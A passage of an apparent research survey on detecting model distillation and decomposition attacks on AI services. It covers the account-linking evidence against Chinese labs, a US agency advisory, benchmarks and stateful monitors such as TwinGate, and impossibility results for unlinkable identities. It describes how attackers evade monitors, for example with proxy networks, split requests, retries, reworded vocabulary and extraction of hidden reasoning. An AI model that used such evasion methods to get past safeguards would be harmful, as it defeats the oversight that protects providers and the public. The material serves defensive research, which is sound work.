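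Counting queries per account would not have worked in the OpenAI case. An account sending four prompts in two days would take about 50 days to reach the roughly 100 queries that PRADA needs before its first test.

### Finding accounts that act together

Anthropic has not published how its tools link accounts, but a small invented example shows the principle.

| Account | Requests a day | Payment card | Network | Prompts |
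|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | 1 | Variations on one template |
| B | 25 | 1 | 2 | Variations on one template |
| C | 35 | 2 | 2 | Variations on one template |
| D | 30 | 2 | 3 | Variations on one template |
| E | 400 | 3 | 4 | Varied |

A limit of 100 requests a day would stop only E, who may be an honest programmer. A and B share a card, B and C share a network, and C and D share another card, so all four are linked even though A and D share neither. A group of 500 accounts linked this way, each sending 30 requests a day, would send 15,000 requests a day, nearly all of them variations on one template.

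Anthropic gives an example of such a template, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might write that, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Timing can also link accounts. Anthropic suspected that DeepSeek was splitting its work among accounts to increase speed and avoid detection. Suppose ten accounts each send a request every ten minutes, staggered one minute apart. Each account looks unremarkable, but their combined requests arrive exactly one minute apart. If ten unrelated customers sent requests at random times and at the same average rate, about 5% of the gaps in their combined traffic would be longer than three minutes (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05).

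However, large services produce many accidental links. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a given feature, about 500,000 pairs will share it by chance. Requiring two such features would reduce the expected number to less than one, but only if the features were independent.

Honest customers' accounts are often linked too. Colleagues at one firm may use the same company card, office network and prompt circulated by email, and a university class may look much the same. The host therefore has to consider what a group is doing as well as how its members are connected. Even then, a firm that tests Claude with thousands of similar questions could look as if it were distilling the model. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* found the same problem in pooled traffic.

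Copiers also hide their queries among those of other customers. According to Anthropic, they buy access from commercial proxy services, which resell Claude and other models through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying with requests from unrelated customers. These requests resemble the dummy queries that can defeat PRADA, except that they come from other paying customers. Banning the whole network would also cut off these customers, some of whom may have no connection with the copying.

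### What the American agencies recommend

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, a date that SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) records. The advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three laboratories that Anthropic had accused in February. It recommends that companies look for abnormal prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and lists three things to monitor:

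- how much an account uses compared with what its subscription costs;
- new accounts that immediately use as much as they are allowed;
- traffic on the scale of a large business.

The first measure is based on how the copiers save money. According to the agencies, they buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, so several people may be using a subscription priced for one. The second would catch an account bought for a short, intense campaign, though it would also flag an enthusiast who sent many prompts on the day they subscribed. Both measures work on accounts that send many prompts, so they would not catch the OpenAI users who averaged four prompts in two days.

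The agencies say that copiers spread their traffic over several providers and routes so that nobody sees all of it. Some requests go directly to the AI company, some go through cloud providers, and some go through aggregators, which sell access to many companies' models through one connection and automatically obscure information about the user. The agencies also describe a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that gets round geographic restrictions. If a company blocks one route, the copier's software switches to another.

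Suppose a copier sends a million requests directly to an AI company, a million through a cloud platform and a million through an aggregator. The AI company might detect the direct requests and ban every account behind them, but the copier could still use the other two routes. The company may also see the aggregator as one large customer, with the copier's requests mixed in with everyone else's. The agencies therefore recommend that AI companies, cloud platforms and aggregators compare what they see.

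Some information sharing had already begun by April, when *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were joining forces against distillation. Sharing helps most when the information identifies the copier on more than one service. A prompt template or payment card might do that, but an account name probably would not.

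The advisory's other recommendation is to alter answers subtly when a company suspects copying, so that they are less useful as training data. Unlike a refusal, an altered answer would not clearly show the copier that it is suspected. However, according to the advisory, copiers have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of answers and detecting such countermeasures. A copier could, for example, ask questions with known answers, or send the same question from several accounts. Small alterations would be harder to notice but would do less damage to the copy. Honest customers wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers, as with PRADA's misleading labels.

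### Four weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that targeted *protected reasoning*, the working that a model writes before its answer and that OpenAI withholds from customers. OpenAI says the operators manipulated the model into reproducing this text in a readable form, and did not break its encryption or get into a database.

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that low-level activity began on July 1 and grew gradually until July 24 and 25, when 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern. By July 28 the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI "fully disrupted" the operation that day. OpenAI published its report on September 30, about nine weeks later.

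The campaign therefore ran for 27 days. OpenAI did not necessarily take that long to recognise it, because a company that discovers a pattern in late July can search its records and find traces from weeks before. OpenAI writes only that the earliest activity it observed was in the first week of July. The disruption came three or four days after the peak that OpenAI described, and the number of suspicious users almost quadrupled in that time. A weekly review could have missed that whole period of growth.

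OpenAI banned the accounts, improved its checks on new sign-ups and expanded its monitoring of networks. It also fixed the bug that had let users carry encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another. Unlike a ban, the fix also protects against copiers OpenAI has not detected. OpenAI has not said how much reasoning the operators obtained.

### The accused companies and the evidence

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered Anthropic's accusations or replied to journalists when TechInformed covered the story in February. Johnson also asked Moonshot to comment on OpenAI's report, but his article includes no reply.

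Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic names the kinds of information it used and expresses "high confidence" in its conclusions, but it did not publish the records. The attribution is harder to judge because proxy services mix requests from many customers. Anthropic does not explain how it separated the three laboratories' requests from everyone else's when it attributed 16 million exchanges to them.

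Johnson's stronger objection is that OpenAI offers no technical evidence for attributing a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. OpenAI told him that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". It is also unsure whether all the activity was related, so the total of 15,000 covers users who behaved similarly, some of whom may have had nothing to do with Moonshot.

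The advisory supports the companies' general claim, and some of its details, such as how copiers check for altered answers, would be hard to learn from query records alone. But some of its dates are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but in that case the period they give is wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. Anyone can run that model on their own computers, without a fraudulent account and without sending queries that a provider could monitor.

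Fortune (2026) questioned where "industry standard practice begins", since AI companies routinely use distillation. Anthropic bases its case on how the laboratories got access. It does not sell Claude commercially in China, and it says the accounts were fraudulent. The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips, and OpenAI has called on Congress to pass legislation and strengthen export controls, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. These are reasons to want evidence that someone outside the companies has examined, though they do not make the detections false.

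### What the companies detected and what they prevented

The totals of 16 million and 28.8 million count requests that Anthropic detected, not copying that it prevented. Claude had presumably answered most of those requests, and whoever collected the answers still has them after a ban. Anthropic also acknowledges that when it bans one account in a proxy network, another takes its place.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic gained an unusually detailed view of how copying works, but it had not yet cut off the campaign, either because it couldn't or because it chose not to.

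Better evidence of prevention came in October, when Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early signs that new methods had cut the data that copiers harvest by about 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning, measured in tokens.

Much of this reduction may have little to do with detecting anomalies. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes three layers of defence. The first restricts access to the reasoning. For example, customers who opened API accounts after August 31, 2026 cannot edit the record of Claude's earlier context, and older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones. The second is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, such as requests to translate it into another language. Only the third, which tightens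 usage limits on accounts that keep trying, depends on an account's history. Anthropic also charges for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Banning an account that quickly limits what it can take, but Anthropic does not report how many accounts lasted longer. If a false-positive rate of 0.1% refers to requests, an honest developer who sent 10,000 would have about ten blocked and would pay for them.

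The reduction of 90% to 99% covers only the copying Anthropic recognises, so it misses any copier who escaped its detectors. A copier who cannot get the full reasoning can also still train on what customers normally see. In Anthropic's test, a model trained on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of programming problems, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The result shows that hiding the reasoning makes copying less effective without ending it, but we cannot tell how much the summaries helped without the same model's score before any copying.

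In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described both protections for single requests and investigations of coordinated campaigns. In internal tests on single requests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If those rates apply to each attempt, an attacker would need about 500 attempts for one success instead of about two, which would give a monitor many more failed attempts to detect. Six AI models carried out the attacks, according to 新智元, so the result depends on how well they imitate a determined human team.

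OpenAI reports more about what it does against coordinated campaigns than about how well it works. It bans whole networks of linked accounts, totalling several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the rate rose sharply in the summer. The increase could mean that OpenAI got better at finding copiers, that there were more of them, or that the same ones kept coming back. If phone verification were the only barrier, a copier could replace 10,000 accounts for about $2,600.

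Strong protection against other kinds of misuse did not deter distillation either. In Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, the only misuse case involving a Fable or Mythos model was illicit distillation. The American agencies state that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

Prevention also costs the companies money, because copiers are paying customers. Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic. It also warned that copiers would move to less protected models if other companies did not build similar defences.

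That seems to have happened within two months. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* cites people with direct knowledge who said Chinese developers were rushing to copy Google's latest Gemini models after Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the same report, *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4*, Google DeepMind saw a sharp rise in unusual demand for two Gemini 4 models, with query patterns that closely matched earlier copying. It was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. Google had not commented publicly on the report, which does not name the Chinese companies.

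The move to Gemini is some of the best evidence that the two crackdowns worked, since copiers would have had little reason to switch if they could still get what they wanted from Claude and GPT. This evidence comes from anonymous sources, but it does not depend on Anthropic's or OpenAI's own measurements. Google's countermeasures may already affect people who are not copying models. *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning* (Montti, 2026) connects Google's efforts against distillation with recent disruption to software that tracks Google search rankings.

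## Attackers who spread requests over identities that cannot be linked

Investigators could find the distillation campaigns because thousands of accounts shared payment cards, timing or prompt templates. An attacker who needs only a few answers can leave far fewer links between accounts. The requests in a decomposition attack may have little in common and come from different accounts, so the service has to work out which ones belong together before it can judge their combined effect.

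*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from an OpenAI report about people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. The fraudsters asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as any jobseeker might, so only the whole set of requests, together with the false names, revealed the fraud.

### Choosing tasks that are worth splitting

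Brown and colleagues wanted to measure how much an attacker gains by splitting a task and how easily a detector can catch this. Most existing tests could not measure either. If a freely available model without safeguards can do the task, the attacker doesn't need the protected model. If the protected model answers when asked directly, the attacker has no reason to split the request. For example, two versions of Claude answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used test of hazardous knowledge.

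The researchers' method for producing better tests, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, had a language model write 4,800 harmful multiple-choice questions and then applied three filters:

1. Several strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer, which suggests that the question has a correct one. This left 4,042 questions.
2. A Claude model with strong safety training had to refuse the question. This left 1,227.
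3. Weak models without safeguards had to get it wrong in at least four of five attempts. This left 50, all about biology.

About 1% of the candidates survived, though an appendix counts 7,500 candidates over three rounds, which would make the rate 0.7%. The same method also produced 15 cybersecurity questions.

Brown and colleagues call the attacker's benefit *misuse uplift*, which is the share of tasks the weak model completes with the strong model's help minus the share it completes alone. The weak model did little better than guessing on the biology questions. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, mainly because it refused the rest. When the weak model split the questions and combined GPT-5's answers, it got 50.6% right. The best of four conventional jailbreaks reached 18.7%.

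The uplift was much smaller for attackers who had better models of their own. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model about ten times larger than the weak one, scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B, which is larger again, scored 73% with or without it. The benchmark therefore needs harder questions as open models improve.

### What a user's history adds

Brown and colleagues then tested whether detectors could distinguish pieces of the refused questions from pieces of WMDP questions, which models answer freely. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

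| Detector | What it reads | AUC for split requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, a safety filter, as released | One request | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard, trained on examples of this attack | One request | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard, trained on examples of this attack | A user's most suspicious requests | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B, a general model | One request | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-70B, a general model | A user's most suspicious requests | 0.86 |

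The trained filter reached 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks, so split requests were clearly harder to recognise. They were harder because the attacker chooses pieces that look innocent. In a language model's internal representations, most of the pieces lay among the harmless questions, while jailbreaks lay near the refused ones.

If a detector reads only a user's latest requests, an attacker can easily evade it by sending enough innocent requests to push the harmful ones out of that set. Brown and colleagues' detector instead keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old, and a language model reads them together.

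This still produced too many false alarms for automatic bans. When the detector was set to catch 90% of attackers, only 13% to 19% of its alarms were correct. The paper calls the remaining 81% to 87% a false-positive rate, but this is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of innocent users flagged. A human reviewer would have to check five to eight accounts to find one attacker. The figures hardly changed when the attacker diluted the harmful requests from one in ten to one in 4,000, whereas a detector that judged each request separately became practically useless at one in 4,000.

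All these results assume that the service can trace each request to the user who sent it. Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker could switch accounts, but argue that this costs money and may itself look unusual.

### Searching for related requests across accounts

Blacklight's shared store can defeat Sybil accounts because the attacker's images resemble one another. The requests that make up a harmful task may not, so a shared store needs another way to match them.

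The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with the earlier requests, from all accounts, that are most similar in meaning. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. About 99% of requests pass with almost no extra delay.

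With ten times as much honest traffic as attack traffic, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and interrupted 2.4% to 3.1% of honest conversations. With a hundred times as much, in one setting, it caught 66% of attacks and interrupted 1.5% of honest conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. Attacks probably make up a much smaller share of traffic on real services, and Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage shrinks as honest traffic grows. At a false-positive rate of 1.5%, a service with a million honest conversations a day would interrupt 15,000 of them.

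Six testers who could see how the monitor worked then attacked it for two months. They found that using different vocabulary could scatter one task over several groups, so the researchers made the monitor search neighbouring groups too. The monitor works best against attackers who repeat themselves, and it caught many of the variations of the same jailbreak that the testers reused from one account to the next.

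Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, describe a detector that ignores account information altogether. It uses two encoders and handles a new request in two steps:

1. An ordinary encoder checks whether the request means nearly the same as an earlier one. If so, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision.
2. Otherwise, a specially trained encoder compares the request with all earlier ones. The training brings pieces of the same harmful task together, even if they are about different subjects, and pushes harmless requests away from them. If the new request lies close enough to an earlier one, TwinGate blocks it.

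On tasks not in its training data, TwinGate blocked at least one piece in 76% of the harmful ones, with a false-positive rate below 0.2% of requests. In one test, the attacker got fewer than two answers, on average, before the first block. Even an attacker who had the detector's weights succeeded only 18% of the time, compared with 99% with no defence.

However, the researchers took the honest requests in these tests from general collections of instructions and did not choose them to match the content of the attacker's pieces. If two honest customers happened to ask for two pieces of the same harmful task, TwinGate could not distinguish them from an attacker with two accounts.

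### Identical traffic with different consequences

That case is the subject of Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Two of the five authors, including the lead author, had also worked on TwinGate, so the paper partly tests their own earlier design. It distinguishes two ways of grouping requests:

- A *linkable group* is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example because they share an account or a payment card.
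- An *access coalition* is a set of requests whose answers reach the same person or team.

An attacker with three unconnected accounts forms one access coalition but appears as three linkable groups. If unrelated people share an account, one linkable group may contain several access coalitions. The service can see only the linkable groups, but the harm depends on who gets the answers.

Suppose a harmful task requires the answers to three different requests, and three accounts with no visible connection each send one of them. In one scenario, a single attacker owns all three accounts and combines the answers on a private computer. In the other, the accounts belong to three strangers who never share anything. The wording, order, timing and account details are the same in both scenarios.

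A detector receives the same input in both worlds, so it must make the same decisions or, if it uses random numbers, make each decision with the same probability. If it allows all three requests, the attacker completes the task in the first world, while nothing bad happens in the second. If it blocks B, it stops the attacker in the first world but wrongly refuses a customer in the second. A more intelligent detector would have the same problem, because anything it calculates from the traffic, including the model's answers and internal activations, would also be the same in both worlds.

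The argument proves that a detector cannot always tell an attack from honest traffic. It doesn't establish how often honest traffic looks like an attack, and that frequency determines how much protection is possible in practice.

### When returning customers help the defender

Suppose that while the attacker sends A, B and C, honest customers send 10 requests for A, 20 for B and 30 for C. Every request comes from a new account, so the service can't tell which are the attacker's. It can stop the attack by withholding just one piece, and it refuses the fewest honest requests if it refuses every request for A. That is 10 of the 60 honest requests, or 17%.

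If the service is willing to refuse only 1% of honest requests, it can afford an average of 0.6 refusals. It could refuse all requests for A on a random 6% of occasions, and the attacker would succeed on the other 94%. Sun and colleagues prove that no rule can do better under these conditions. The attacker's lowest possible success rate is

1 − β / d

where β is the share of these honest requests that the service is willing to refuse, and d is the share it would have to refuse to stop every attack. If β is larger than d, the success rate is zero.

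The defender can do much better if honest customers return. Suppose all ten honest requests for A come from one firm's account. If the service refuses each account's first request for A and allows later ones, the firm loses one answer instead of ten, while an attacker who requests A only once from a new account gets no answer. In Sun and colleagues' dataset, returning customers reduced d from 17.5% to 0.8%.

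Real traffic would presumably fall in between. When the researchers assigned honest requests to groups at random and let the defence refuse 1% of them, the attacker's median success rate was 80%.

### Why retries remove the advantage

A genuine new customer would also fail the firm's test on the first request, and might well try again. If the service accepts the second attempt, it also accepts an attacker who tries twice. If it keeps refusing, it wrongly refuses the new customer several times. When each side can make up to R attempts and an attacker's attempts look like an honest customer's, the attacker's lowest possible success rate becomes

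1 − β / (d × [R − (R − 1)β])

The table shows the result when β is 1%.

| Honest customers | One attempt | Two attempts | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a new identity each time (d = 17.5%) | 94% | 97% | over 99% |
| Return in recognisable groups (d = 0.8%) | 0% | 37% | 92% |

The effect of R depends on how the service counts its mistakes. The formula counts every refused request, so a customer who is refused sixteen times counts sixteen times. If the service instead counts only customers who never get an answer, and counts each of them once, R drops out of the formula and the first column applies to any number of attempts. Protection is therefore still possible when customers can retry, but only if the service keeps refusing some honest customers however often they ask.

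By retrying, an attacker also learns what gets through, much as refusals revealed this in the 2023 attack on image detectors, but the service doesn't learn whether a refusal was justified. Suppose the most successful way of presenting each request gets past the detector 30% of the time, independently on each attempt. An attacker who needs three answers and has one attempt at each will get all three 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. With ten attempts at each, the attacker will succeed (1 − 0.7¹⁰)³, or about 92%, of the time.

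Sun and colleagues simulated an attacker who used a standard statistical method to learn from the service's decisions and favour approaches that had worked before. This attacker's median success rate was 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one who never changed approach.

### Ten policies on 91 tasks

To test real detectors, Sun and colleagues wrote 500 programming tasks with unauthorised purposes and ran them only in an isolated environment. As in Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a task qualified only if protected models refused it outright and the attacker's own model couldn't complete it alone. The protected service also had to answer every piece of the task separately, and the combined program had to work. The researchers used nine tasks for development and screened the other 491, of which 262 qualified.

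They then generated honest requests for the same pieces of functionality in other settings, and ran the resulting code to check that it did the same job. For 91 tasks, every piece had at least ten of these matched requests, for a total of 11,393. They also used 1.5 million ordinary requests, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. They rotated which version of each request belonged to the attacker, so a detector could not succeed by recognising a particular wording.

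A policy was acceptable only if it refused at most 1% of matched honest requests and at most 0.5% of ordinary ones. The ten policies were eight detectors, an idealised policy that knew exactly which piece each request would supply, and a baseline with no defence. The table shows the results when the attacker had one attempt at each piece. The last two columns cover task families that the researchers had not used to train or adjust the detectors.

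| Policy | Attack success, main test | Matched honest requests refused | Attack success, unseen families | Matched honest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 95% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety filter | 100% | 0% | 99% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grouping by meaning, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
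| Judge with a running summary | 98% | 0.6% | 3% | 65% |
| Judge with descriptions of the harmful tasks | 94% | 1.4% | 49% | 19% |
| Judge with a list of capabilities supplied | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 94% | 1.4% | 83% | 4.6% |
| Exact knowledge of every piece | 0% | 22% | 0% | 25% |

No policy within the limits stopped more than about 2% of attacks. The policies that stopped many more did so by refusing many honest requests. On the unseen families, when matched honest requests were most plentiful, every policy within the limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them on the second.

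Detectors did better when few honest customers requested the same pieces as the attacker. When each of the attacker's requests had one matched honest request, the judge with a running summary cut the attacker's first-attempt success rate to 40% while staying within the limits, but the rate rose to 84% with five attempts.

The test put some of the detectors at a disadvantage. Four used a small language model as a judge and gave it only the first 400 characters of each request. For nearly all the matched honest requests, those characters contained background text but none of the actual request. TwinGate at first read less than 5% of a typical request. When the researchers corrected this, it recognised the pieces better but still blocked nothing within the limits. These five results are therefore weak evidence of how well improved versions might work.

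The idealised policy is better evidence that more accurate recognition alone would not solve the problem, because it makes no mistakes about what a request supplies. When it refused any request that would complete a harmful task, no matter who sent it, it stopped every attack but also refused about a quarter of the matched honest requests. When it instead kept a separate record for each linkable group, it refused no honest requests, but an attacker who used new identities always succeeded.

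In one simulation, only 0.061% of honest requests were for any of the pieces, so an idealised policy that refused a quarter of those would affect about one honest request in 6,400. But the refusals would fall on the few customers who need that functionality for their work. The policy also relies on a complete list of harmful tasks and their pieces, which no real service has.

### How realistic the assumptions are

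The attacker in these tests can get new identities for free. Real accounts cost money, but splitting a task requires very few of them. On the unseen families, an attacker needed an average of 3.45 identities per task against most of the detectors, which would cost about $0.90 at $0.26 per phone verification.

Identities that the service can't link are harder to obtain than identities that just have different names. Attackers reuse cards, networks and phrases, as the distillation campaigns and the two-month test both showed. The proof doesn't apply when the service can see such clues, because it assumes that the visible traffic contains no hint of who is sharing answers. However, an attacker with four accounts has fewer chances to make such a mistake than one with 24,000.

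The attacker must also combine the answers somewhere that the service can't see. A 2026 study by Brown and colleagues showed that this is practical. An open model solved none of a set of difficult security exercises on its own, but solved 37% to 40% of them when it gave pieces to a stronger model, which was never given the whole task, and assembled the results.

The assumption about honest customers is the least certain. Sun and colleagues point out that public records of chatbot use do not show who shares answers, or reliably show which accounts belong together. Their matched requests are artificial, and all the tasks involve programming. Nobody outside the companies knows how many honest customers ask for the pieces of a typical harmful task, or how often those customers return. A piece that few people need would be much easier to protect than a common one.

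### Verified identity

Identity checks let a defender link accounts that were verified with the same passport. Anthropic introduced such a check for some of Claude's capabilities in 2026. Users may have to provide a government photo ID and a live selfie through the company Persona, according to ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital driving licences, student cards or temporary paper documents, according to its *Identity verification* page. This makes it harder to pass with someone else's papers, but it also excludes honest people who have only a digital or temporary ID. Persona holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic says contracts limit how its partners may use them. Some users still worried about what would happen to their data, as TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification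 to access certain capabilities* reported.

A verified name also doesn't show who receives an answer. Two verified people can share their answers privately, and a criminal can pay others to open accounts. But recruiting people is slower than buying phone numbers, and riskier because each recruit can identify the organiser.

The service also needs to keep its records long enough to link an attacker's requests. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on deployed models, reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google's cloud platform keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for some of the most capable models. An attacker who waits longer than that between requests could use the same verified account throughout without the service linking them. Storing logs for longer would prevent this but further reduce customers' privacy.

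### A price on new accounts

Charging more for accounts works well against attacks that use up thousands of them, such as the automated jailbreak search that the AI Security Institute tested, but much less well against attacks that need three or four. At $100 per new account, the average task in Sun and colleagues' test would still cost only about $345, and every honest new user would have to pay the $100 too. A refundable deposit would be fairer, but the attacker might also get it back, since each request looks harmless.

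Account prices could still help by limiting retries. If the service closed or restricted an account after each refusal, the attacker would need a new account for every retry. Sixteen attempts at every piece would then be expensive, and the service might keep some of the advantage that returning customers give it. However, this would be harsh on a newcomer whose first request was refused.

### Control over how customers use the answers

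A service can also make the answers harder to combine. Sun and colleagues suggest limiting which tools a customer may use, running programs in an isolated environment, or requiring authorisation for particular capabilities. For example, a service could run code on its own computers and return only the result. This would prevent an attacker from building the code into a larger program, but it would also prevent an honest developer from using it in a product.

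Authorisation could be much narrower than a general identity check. For each harmful task it knows about, the service might restrict one essential piece to verified customers and leave the other pieces open to everyone. An attacker would need a verified account to get that piece, while most honest customers would never encounter the check. This would protect only against tasks the service had anticipated, and only if the attacker could not get the missing piece elsewhere.

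## How the cases compare and how to test a detector against an adaptive attacker

Query detectors differ in what they look for, whose queries they compare and how they respond to a match. The table compares eleven of them. The percentages in the last column are attack success rates, and the ranges cover different attacks and image collections.

| Detector | What it looks for | Query store | Response | False alarms in published tests | Who attacked it, and with what result |
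|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Regular distances between queries | Per account | Block or mislead | 0–0.6% of 50-query blocks | Designers: padding takes 3–10 dummies per useful query |
| Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector | Near-copies of one picture | Per account | Ban | 0.1% of queries | Feng and colleagues: 98–100%, using 2–21 accounts |
| Blacklight | Shared image segments | Shared | Refusal | 0.37% of ImageNet pictures, 32% of video frames | Feng and colleagues: 38–100% |
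| PIHA | Similar perceptual hashes | Shared | Refusal | 0.17% of queries, 24% of video frames | Feng and colleagues: 46–100% |
| MalProtect | Six signs of unusual programs | Shared | The answer "malware" | Close to the classifier's own errors | Designers: adapting barely helped |
| GWAD | Changes from one query to the next | One stream | Alarm | 0–1.3% of queries, 18% of film faces | Ali and colleagues: 99.5%, with an ordinary attack |
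| Query Provenance Analysis | Trees of related queries | Shared | Refusal | 0.04% of queries, 0.23% of video frames | Designers: 4% on average. Ali and colleagues: 34.5% in one run, 54.5% after five |
| AdvQDet | Similar pictures | Shared | Repeat of an earlier answer | 97% of photographs of one skin cancer | Ali and colleagues: 21% in one run, 39% after ten |
| Lee and colleagues' detector | Similar pictures, then trends in confidence | Shared | Alarm | None of 300 honest runs | Designers: no success in 80 runs, first phase only |
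| Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor | Suspicious requests with similar meanings | Shared | Interruption | 1.5–3.1% of honest conversations | Six testers: varied vocabulary led to a redesign |
| TwinGate | Pieces of one harmful task | Shared | Block | Under 0.2% of requests | Designers: 18%. Sun, Zhao and colleagues: 100% |

The false-alarm figures can't be used to rank the detectors, because they count different things, from single queries to whole conversations. They also depend heavily on the traffic. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, PIHA wrongly flagged 0.17% of ordinary queries but 24% of frames from YouTube videos.

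Nearly all the detectors start by comparing pairs of queries, including those that later examine a whole sequence. An attacker who defeats this first step leaves the later ones with nothing to examine. To evade a detector that stores each account's queries separately, the attacker needs more accounts, whereas a store shared across accounts forces the attacker to disguise or delay queries. The attacker learns something from a ban or a refusal but nothing from a silent alarm.

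Detectors did worse than their designers had reported when other researchers tested them with a new attack or one the designers had left out. Only the designers have published attacks on MalProtect and on Lee and colleagues' detector, so those results deserve less weight.

### What the attacker knows, sees and may spend

A test result applies only to a particular kind of attacker, so the tester should describe that attacker first. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) does this clearly for a monitor that checks a language model's answers one at a time. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues train the model so that its internal activations point in a secret direction whenever an answer breaks the rules. Their attacker knows the method and has the original model, unlimited queries and unlimited computing power. The attacker can build copies of the monitor that use other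 directions, but doesn't know the secret one. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that security should rest on a secret key rather than a secret method.

Aremu and colleagues set every monitor to flag 1% of harmless answers. Attacks prepared on copies got past each of the other monitors at least 79% of the time, and past theirs less than half as often. In their test, the attacker never learns whether the monitor raised an alarm, which matches a company that reviews alarms privately. A detector that visibly refuses queries needs a harder test, in which the attacker sees the refusals.

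They also call an attack adaptive only if the attacker used the output of some version of the monitor to build or choose it, so running a standard attack against a new detector doesn't count. They take this approach from a 2020 paper by Tramèr and others, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which called for attacks built with knowledge of the defence.

For an image detector with a shared store, a tester might specify the following:

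| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the model return one particular wrong label |
| Limit on the finished image | No colour value changes by more than 5% of its range |
| What the attacker knows | How the detector works, but not its salts or threshold |
| What the attacker sees | The label, any refusal and any ban |
| What the attacker may spend | 100,000 queries, 50 accounts, $500 and 30 days |
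| Honest traffic | A month of real queries, including video from fixed cameras |

The time limit should cover several resets of the store, or the test will miss an attacker who waits for them.

### Running the test

The detector should run throughout the test, as it did in 2023, including while the attacker is looking for its threshold. Otherwise the attacker can find the threshold without risking detection. Honest traffic should also run throughout, because it can help either side. It fills a shared store with pictures that may collide with the attacker's, but it also separates attack queries that GWAD needs to receive one after another.

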